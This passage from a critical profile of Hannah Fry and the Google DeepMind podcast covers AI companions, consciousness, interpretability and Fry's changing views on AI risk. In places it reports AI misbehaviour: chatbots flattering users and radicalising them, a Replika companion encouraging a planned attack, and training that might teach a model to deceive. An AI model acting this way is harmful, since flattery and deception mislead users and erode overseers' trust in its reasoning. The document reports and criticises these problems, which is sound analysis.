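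Fry asked whether people should want to think of their AI as human. Gabriel said it depends on the context. Natural speech makes an assistant easier to use, but people can forget what they are talking to. He was clear that an AI shouldn't pretend to be human. He expected users to tell assistants things they would never have thought to tell a computer, so developers would need safeguards, probably including some way for the assistant to push back.

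He was fairly positive about AI companions. He said users report better wellbeing, and that they get on better with other people because they can rehearse conversations. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, since the people who keep using a companion are likely to be the ones it suits. Gabriel's own standard was stricter. He said the relationship should be good for the user's long-term health and shouldn't undermine their autonomy.

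Fry's best question was about the market. People want the car that will save their own life, she said, and they will want the assistant that gives them the advantage. But everyone else will want that assistant too. If a road closes and a hundred assistants send their drivers down the same quick side street, the street jams. All hundred drivers might have done better if the assistants had split them between two routes. Gabriel answered, roughly, that assistants don't have to compete in a "chaotic market system" and could work together for their users.

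That would work well for traffic. It is harder when people want different things, because someone has to decide which driver gets the slower road, most obviously the company that runs the assistants. Gabriel's paper offers a useful idea for this, tetradic value alignment, which the episode also covers. An assistant has to answer to four parties: its user, its developer, society, and the assistant itself as an agent. It can go wrong by favouring any of them too much, so an assistant that serves Google at its user's expense is misaligned even if it does exactly what Google intended.

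Google published the transcript in a newsletter for its office software, under an introduction that promotes several of its assistant products. The newsletter omits about two minutes on deception from the full episode. Google says it edited for clarity and length, which required some cuts, but this one is unfortunate in a piece about whether people can trust assistants.

### Murray Shanahan on consciousness

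Murray Shanahan is a principal scientist at DeepMind but also a professor at Imperial College London, so he is a little more independent than most of the guests. In Google DeepMind's *Consciousness, Reasoning and the Philosophy of AI with Murray Shanahan* (2025), he and Fry discussed the film *Ex Machina*, which he had been involved with, and alternatives to the Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell it from a human. In the film, the tester knows from the start that Ava is a robot, and the question is whether he will still think she is conscious. Shanahan named this the Garland test, after the film's director.

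Fry and Shanahan spent almost ten of the 43 minutes on AI consciousness and an analogy with octopuses. Shanahan's published work explains that the octopus is a helpful case because its body and nervous system are very unlike ours, yet people who spend time with one, watching it explore and react to them, often come to treat it as conscious. They can do this because they share a world with it. A chatbot can talk but has no body for people to encounter, so Shanahan thinks our ordinary ways of talking about consciousness don't straightforwardly apply to it. He prefers to say that it plays a character. If it writes that it is afraid of being switched off, it is producing what such a character would say, which is poor evidence of fear.

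The argument is persuasive about chatbots, but it gets weaker as developers give AI bodies and memories. When Fry returned to the subject with Legg that December, he said he didn't think current systems were conscious, and that a group at the company was looking at the question for future ones. He had asked leading experts whether an imaginary Gemini 10 would be conscious if it were in a humanoid robot, learned, remembered its own history and talked about its consciousness. Some said probably yes and some said probably not, but none was sure. Legg's only firm prediction was that people will disagree about it.

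### Security, agents and looking inside the model

In 2025 Fry discussed cyber security with Four Flynn of Google DeepMind in two episodes, covering who the attackers are, how they trick people, and what new problems autonomous agents may bring. She went further in June 2026 with an episode on agents, which Moon.fm lists as *When millions of AI agents meet*. It returns to Gabriel's question and includes sections on traps that people could set for agents and on "cognitive monoculture", the danger that agents built on the same few models will all make the same mistake at once.

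July's *Understanding the inner thoughts of AI* is probably the most substantial safety episode so far. The guest, Neel Nanda, works on interpretability, which means finding out what goes on inside a model. A common tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a network's tangled activity down into many separate features, only a few of them active at once, in the hope that people can recognise what each one represents. Fry and Nanda spent about ten minutes on chain-of-thought monitoring, which bears on a question Legg had left open in December, whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted. They spent nearly fourteen minutes on auditing models for safety and also discussed the limits of interpretability.

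The October episode was about watermarks, hidden patterns that let someone check whether AI made a picture, recording or text. The company now has a version for AI-designed proteins, meant to help trace misuse without changing what the protein does. A watermark can only identify work from tools that add one, though, and a person designing something dangerous would have good reason to use one that doesn't.

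### What another interviewer got from Legg

Critics have written very little about the podcast, although it reached number 33 in Apple's British science chart in June 2026. A listener's 2022 review on Chartable calls it a great look behind the scenes and says Fry has the perfect personality, voice and accent for it. Any argument that a company can't commission a proper examination of itself therefore has to be based on the episodes.

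The 2024 episode on regulation supports that argument quite well. Fry asked whether governments can regulate AI without stifling innovation, and whether their current plans were heading in the right direction. Her only guest was Nicklas Lundblad, DeepMind's own director of public policy. He may well have been fair and well informed, but a broadcaster wouldn't normally assess water regulation by interviewing only a water company's head of public policy.

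Legg's interviews allow a more direct comparison. The independent interviewer Dwarkesh Patel talked to him for 44 minutes on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, slightly less time than Fry had with him in 2025. Patel asked what DeepMind's overall effect had been on safety and on capabilities, meaning what AI can do. Legg said it was hard to judge. He said DeepMind had always had a safety group, but its first recruit, in about 2013, would only work on safety part-time because he feared for his career. Patel tried again, pointing out that people say DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all set out to make AI safer but may mostly have made it arrive sooner.

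"I think we have accelerated capabilities," Legg said. He added that much of the progress would have happened before long anyway, since several groups often reach good ideas at about the same time. It is still a striking thing for a founder to say, and Fry didn't ask him about it in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025).

Patel also pressed Legg harder on alignment than Fry did. When Legg gave him an early version of system two safety, Patel replied that understanding ethics isn't the same as following it, since a model that has read Mao also understands Maoist ethics. He asked in about six ways how developers could make sure that a model adopts the values they choose. Legg eventually said that they would have to specify the principles and then keep checking the model's reasoning. When Patel asked whether rewarding a model for seeming ethical might teach it to deceive,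 Legg agreed that this kind of training has "some dangerous aspects". Fry asked Legg how to embed ethics in a model and make sure it reasoned in the right direction, then moved on to how the company releases its systems.

Patel left out a lot that Fry covered, including consciousness and people losing their jobs. Fry asked whether AGI would mean massive inequality, with people who had nothing left to offer the economy "completely left behind". Legg conceded that exchanging work for a share of what society produces "may not work the same anymore". He expected there to be much more wealth, but didn't know how to share it.

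Some of this difference comes from the audience. Patel's listeners follow AI closely, while Fry has to explain it to people who don't. But anyone can understand the question of whether DeepMind has made the danger worse, so the audience doesn't explain why Fry left it out. She more likely did so because DeepMind commissions the podcast, though two interviews two years apart aren't enough to prove that.

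DeepMind's staff seem willing to talk about safety. A week before the Legg episode came out, Robert Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours recorded an interview with Rohin Shah, the company's head of AGI safety. Shah thought catastrophic misalignment was plausible but unlikely. The harder problem, he said, was getting safety work done within the competing constraints of a frontier AI company. A programme with Fry's access could explore that problem.

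### Weapons, and a late safety report

Google made two decisions in 2025 that an independent interviewer would probably have raised. In February it removed from its AI principles a promise not to develop AI for weapons. In March it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a report on its safety testing, and a short report followed weeks later. Critics, including a group of British MPs, said this broke a commitment to openness that Google had made at an international summit in 2024.

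Fry and Legg discussed neither in December, and no episode is about either. It is stranger that they left out the safety report, because they did discuss the safety tests the company runs before release, and the obvious next question was why the public had to wait for the results.

In the company's defence, it has let Fry ask about existential threats, mass unemployment, sycophancy and the race between companies, and has published the answers, including some awkward ones. Its guests often admit that they don't know. A programme with no access would get fewer of these admissions, and Fry knows enough mathematics to notice when an answer about probability doesn't work. The commission seems to limit the subject matter. Guests speak freely about AI in general, but much less often about what Google has done.

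Fry has also interviewed the same people repeatedly over seven years, so listeners can compare what they say with what they or their colleagues said before. In December 2025 Hassabis told her about the slower, more careful route he had once planned. Eleven months later she talked to Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, about why real-world products are essential to building AGI.

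## What does Fry herself say about the dangers of AI, and has she changed her mind?

On the podcast Fry mostly asks other people about AGI. Her own opinions are scattered across talks, interviews and television programmes. Her view of what AI is has barely changed, but in 2018 she thought human-level AI was very distant, and by early 2026 she thought it was close.

### Overcrowding on Mars

While promoting *Hello World* in 2018, Fry spoke at the Royal Society of Arts, where at least two people in the audience asked whether AI would wipe out the human race. According to DataIQ, a trade publication about data, she answered that worrying about evil AI is like worrying about overcrowding on Mars, a comparison the Stanford computer scientist Andrew Ng had made in 2015. She said nobody had even replicated the brain of a worm with 280 neurons (the usual count is 302), and people have billions. "We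 are a long, long way away," she concluded, so there were more pressing concerns.

Someone else in the audience objected that many AI researchers had criticised the Mars comparison, and that the real concern was buggy software, not evil software. Fry replied that people who say this may have an ulterior motive, because there is money to be made if the public believes evil AI is around the corner. A company selling driverless cars, for example, gains if people think it understands sentient AI.

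This is a weak reply. A financial motive is a good reason to check someone's argument, but she didn't check it, and the objection had nothing to do with sentience. The objection was also very close to her own view. Much of *Hello World* is about software that causes unintended harm, and that December she told Numberphile about a self-driving vehicle that had learned to follow grass verges. The objector was in effect asking what happens when a far more capable system has a fault like that. If profit makes claims about AI suspect, that also applies to DeepMind, whose podcast she began presenting the following year.

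Democracy was one of the concerns she did find pressing. She said Facebook's personalised newsfeeds meant that voters no longer shared the same information, so they argued about slightly different things. She also agreed with a suggestion from the audience that "intelligent assistance" would be a better name than artificial intelligence, and joked that the term "AI" adds 10% to the funding a project can get.

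### Gorillas and spreadsheets

Fry soon spent more time on the question she had brushed aside. In 2021, the BBC's Reith Lectures were given by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about machines with the wrong objectives. Fry and Adam Rutherford made a companion series for Radio 4, *Rutherford and Fry on Living with AI*, as part of *The Curious Cases of Rutherford & Fry*. In the last episode, they discussed alignment with Adrian Weller of the Alan Turing Institute and Brian Christian, who wrote *The Alignment Problem*.

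In July 2024 she was still fairly relaxed about AI. She told the Chartered IIA that governments needed to address "legitimate concerns" about safety and employment, but that she wasn't so worried about a complete collapse of economies or jobs. She expected people who use AI to replace people who don't. She also said ChatGPT and Gemini were no more likely to become conscious than Wikipedia.

The line about jobs is less comforting than it sounds, because one person with AI could replace many people without it. Legg's example of the shrinking team of software engineers fits that line. By the time he gave it, in December 2025, Fry was herself asking about the people who would lose their jobs.

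On 12 September 2024, Fry presented a programme on superintelligence, which opened the second series of Bloomberg's *The Future with Hannah Fry*. The first series began in February 2023, according to Bloomberg Media's *Bloomberg Adds New Original Series The Future with Hannah Fry*. Fry started with gorillas, which shared an ancestor with humans about ten million years ago. Humans became more intelligent, and the gorillas' future now depends on what humans choose to do. The worry is that superintelligent AI could put people in the gorillas' position.

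Rocha's *The AI Boom* names four of Fry's guests, and Recall's *What Does the AI Boom Really Mean for Humanity?* (2024) summarises the discussion. Russell talked about misalignment, feared that the money at stake would push safety aside, and wanted regulation as strict as that for medicines. Sergey Levine showed Fry robot arms that predict the results of their movements before, say, putting an object on a towel. He thought AI might need to act in the physical world before it could become superintelligent. Melanie Mitchell was more measured about what AI can do. Ed Boyden, a neuroscientist, is trying to map brains, starting with the kind of worm Fry mentioned in 2018.

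By the end of the programme, Fry's view was close to the one she had given at the Royal Society of Arts. She thought the most advanced AI was more like a spreadsheet than even a simple animal, and that the immediate dangers were racial bias and fake news. But Russell's argument applies even to a machine that is nothing like an animal's brain, because it can still pursue the wrong objective and can do more damage as it gets more capable.

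BBC Two showed the episode on 28 October 2026, more than two years after Bloomberg did. The Irish Times' *The Future with Hannah Fry on BBC Two* (2026) mentioned the gorillas in its headline and described Fry as on much firmer ground than she had been on *Celebrity Traitors*. The episode could mislead viewers about her latest views on AI, because she had said something quite different about its future that winter.

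### "Really not far away at all"

In early 2026 Bethan Ackerley interviewed Fry for *New Scientist*. Fry found the definition of AGI somewhat hazy, but if it meant being at least as good as most people at any task that involves a computer, she thought it was "really not far away at all". The magazine's description of the video, reproduced on the web page *videos by others*, also quotes her as expecting "seismic changes" in the next five to ten years, though she didn't put a date on AGI itself.

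That is a big change from "a long, long way away" in under eight years, but it comes partly from measuring progress differently. In 2018 she judged it by whether anyone could copy a brain, and in 2026 by what desk work a machine could do. By the second measure, it doesn't matter that nobody has built a convincing artificial worm. This is how she can believe both that AI resembles a spreadsheet and that AGI is near.

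Fry doesn't seem to have explained publicly why her estimate changed. The obvious reason is that chatbots arrived in the meantime and proved good at a huge range of tasks, which makes the change unsurprising. She has come closer to explaining a change in how she sees the harms. The Open University's *AI Confidential* reports that, at a screening of her BBC series, she said of the things she was already studying that meeting people whose lives an algorithm had ruined "changes how they look".

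### General relativity from the books of 1900

Fry did think AI had an important limit. *AI Isn't as Powerful as We Think*, a written summary of the *New Scientist* video, reports that she distinguished between interpolation and extrapolation. She thought AI was excellent at finding unexplored connections within existing human knowledge, but couldn't expand the boundaries of that knowledge or come up with truly new abstractions. As a test, she imagined giving an AI everything people knew up to 1900, and she didn't think it would produce general relativity.

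This is compatible with AGI being close, since hardly anyone who works at a computer could produce general relativity either. In Legg's terms, she was predicting minimal AGI but doubting full AGI. When she had asked him about Einstein in December, he thought machines would reach that level.

Results from the autumn of 2026 count against her claim. AI systems proved results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and there was formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, in the field of Fry's doctorate. A theorem that nobody could prove is, in the ordinary sense, beyond the edge of the map. Fry could reply that people had posed the problems, and that a proof only draws out what the axioms already imply. But by that standard nearly all mathematics is interpolation, including most prize-winning work by human mathematicians, so the limit no longer separates AI from people.

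Proving someone else's conjecture is different from inventing a new concept, so these proofs don't show whether AI could pass her test. The test also has problems. By 1900 mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory, so Einstein's achievement was partly to connect existing knowledge. An AI trained only on old books would also have far less training data than a modern one, and it might fail for that reason alone.

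Her views on methods were better founded. She thought researchers were neglecting reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Formal checking has since become important to AI mathematics because it lets people trust a long proof without relying on the model that wrote it.

### A tool that people treat as a person

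Most of the harm Fry now worries about doesn't depend on AI being brilliant. She starts from the view that AI is a tool. *New Scientist* headlined its written interview with her "AI can do some superhuman things but so can forklifts". Fry wants people to stop assuming that a powerful machine is also wise. Legg had used cranes to make nearly the opposite point.

They find this difficult because the machine talks. Fry argues that people evolved to see a mind in anything that seems sociable, and that this isn't confined to the gullible. She had met a completely ordinary woman who was convinced that AI was a new alien species and that humans had to help it be born safely.

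Fry warned about chatbots' sycophancy in *'I don't think it's that weird'*, a BBC Science Focus interview about the series. She gave the example of someone who has a row and then uses a chatbot as a therapist. A human therapist would sympathise but might also ask about the other person's side, while the chatbot is likely to leave its user believing that only they were right. Fry thinks it is "incredibly easy" to radicalise oneself in this way. She told *New Scientist* about people who had divorced, quit their jobs or lost money on shares because they treated a chatbot's advice as authoritative.

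This develops her 2018 worry about newsfeeds. Facebook sorted people into groups that saw different news, and a chatbot can do the same to one person at a time, which is the problem of "echo chambers of one" she had raised with Hassabis.

As a precaution, Fry tells chatbots to find her biases and say when she is wrong, but she has to repeat this throughout a conversation because they keep drifting back to agreeing with her. She is a professor who makes programmes about sycophancy and still has to do this, so most users won't manage it, which is why she thinks the remedy has to lie mainly in the design. She suggested that companies could design their systems to recognise when a user is becoming distressed or addicted.

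But she also identified why companies may not go far enough. People want an encouraging chatbot, and if a company makes its chatbot more honest, some of them will leave for one that flatters them. A rule that applied to every company would remove that disadvantage. Russell's comparison with medicines suggests such a rule, since drug makers can't choose to skip the trials. In these interviews Fry discusses what companies could do, but not who should make them do it.

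### *AI Confidential*

Fry made her case about these harms at greatest length in *AI Confidential with Hannah Fry*, which BBC Two broadcast in three parts on 23 February, 2 March and 9 March 2026, according to Episode Calendar. Curious Films made it with the Open University. Each episode raises the question of who is to blame when software is involved in something terrible.

The first is about Jaswant Singh Chail, a lonely teenager who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had created a companion called Sarai on the chatbot app Replika. According to TV Guide's *AI Confidential with Hannah Fry*, they exchanged 5,000 messages in three weeks, and Sarai's messages encouraged him to go through with it. A court held Chail responsible and sentenced him to nine years in 2023.

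Fry put the case to Eugenia Kuyda, who created Replika. According to The Irish Times' *AI Confidential with Hannah Fry*, Kuyda argued that nobody blames the maker of a knife for a stabbing. The comparison fails because a knife can't encourage its owner to stab someone. Kuyda seems to have had some concerns herself. She later said she was stepping back from Replika after users complained about the effects of deep friendships with machines, and that "it was starting to weigh on me".

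Fry also met Jacob van Lier, a Dutchman who went on to "marry" his AI companion, Aiva. He knows she isn't real and says she makes him happy. Fry doesn't think this is especially weird. She sees mild forms of artificial romance as interactive romantic fiction, and starts to worry when the relationship excludes everyone else. Banning it would leave lonely people with nothing, since good human relationships aren't available to everybody.

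While making the programme, Fry changed her mind about one thing, "grief tech", which imitates the voices of the dead. Justin Harrison built an AI version of his late mother and now sells the technology. Fry had lost her father a few months earlier, and says she first thought Harrison was irresponsible and that grief was necessary. He cloned her voice from a sample. Talking to the copy made her imagine a last conversation with her father, and she cried. Afterwards she thought the technology could help in the worst early stage of grief, though perhaps not permanently.

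One moving demonstration is weak evidence that the voice helps bereaved people, who might feel worse after six months of using it. But the demonstration is good evidence for Fry's argument about design, because the voice affected her even though she knew exactly what it was and how Harrison had made it.

The second episode covers two cases involving driverless cars. In one, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. Fry had mentioned the death in *Prospect* that year, in one short sentence in a list of algorithms that had gone wrong. Eight years later she went to meet Rafaela Vasquez, who had been behind the wheel to take over if the car made a mistake. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment and got three years' probation. This allocation of blame is uncomfortable because a company that relies on a human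 backup ought to allow for automation bias.

In the third episode, Fry looked at the use of algorithms in American healthcare and at Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accused of murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson in 2024. The Open University is sensibly cautious in saying only that an algorithm "may have influenced" the case, since an algorithm that helps to refuse someone treatment doesn't make anyone else kill. Who is responsible for the refusal is a separate question. It is closer to Fry's older work on COMPAS, because a patient may be no more able to inspect the software than Paul Zilly was.

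The Irish Times called the first episode absorbing and its message stark, and liked how Fry kept a straight face with van Lier and shared her own grief. The Times gave the series four stars and found it sobering, but noted a true-crime tone, according to Particle.news' *Hannah Fry's 'AI Confidential' Puts Chatbots' Psychological Risks Under the Microscope*. Episode titles such as "Death by Driverless Car" and "The Assassin and the Algorithm" clearly fit that description. The tone suits Fry's argument badly, because she is most scared of a slow drift away from other people, which she calls "much more quietly dangerous" than driverless cars. The crossbow incident at Windsor Castle is a poor illustration of that drift.

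### Spain's electricity, and the millennium bug

Fry also worries about sudden disasters. Talking to BBC Science Focus about AI agents, she first described one that books a holiday by negotiating with a travel company's agent, which might not act in the customer's interest. She then asked what would happen if someone set up an agent and it shut down the power to Spain. She said so much infrastructure depends on the internet that "you can imagine worse and worse situations", but added that the companies know about the risk and are trying to design around it.

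An agent can do this without being a creature or wanting anything in the human sense. It only has to pursue a goal, whether its user's or a mistaken version of it, with access to the wrong controls. The objector at the Royal Society of Arts had been trying to make roughly this point about bugs.

Fry's position on the largest risk, an AI takeover, is still unclear. When BBC Science Focus asked whether the bots would take over the world, she said, "Not if I have anything to do with it!" She then described a future in which AI delivers fusion power and cures every disease, called it "on the table", and said it was as much a fantasy as AI taking over. She seems to mean that both are remote but possible, which is more than she would grant in 2018.

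Her attitude to worrying has changed more clearly. She now says "there's power in the worry", and in the *New Scientist* interview she compared AI with the Y2K bug. Many older computers stored only the last two digits of the year and might have treated 2000 as 1900. Programmers spent years fixing them, and very little went wrong. Her point was that the best outcome for AI would be similar, with people worrying enough to prevent disaster.

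It's a good answer to anyone who thinks a disaster that didn't happen was never a danger. But the programmers knew what the fault was and when it would cause failures, and they could test a repair by setting a computer's clock forward. Their employers also had every reason to pay for repairs, because their own payroll and billing systems would fail without them. A company with a flattering chatbot has less reason to fix it, since the flattery helps keep customers.
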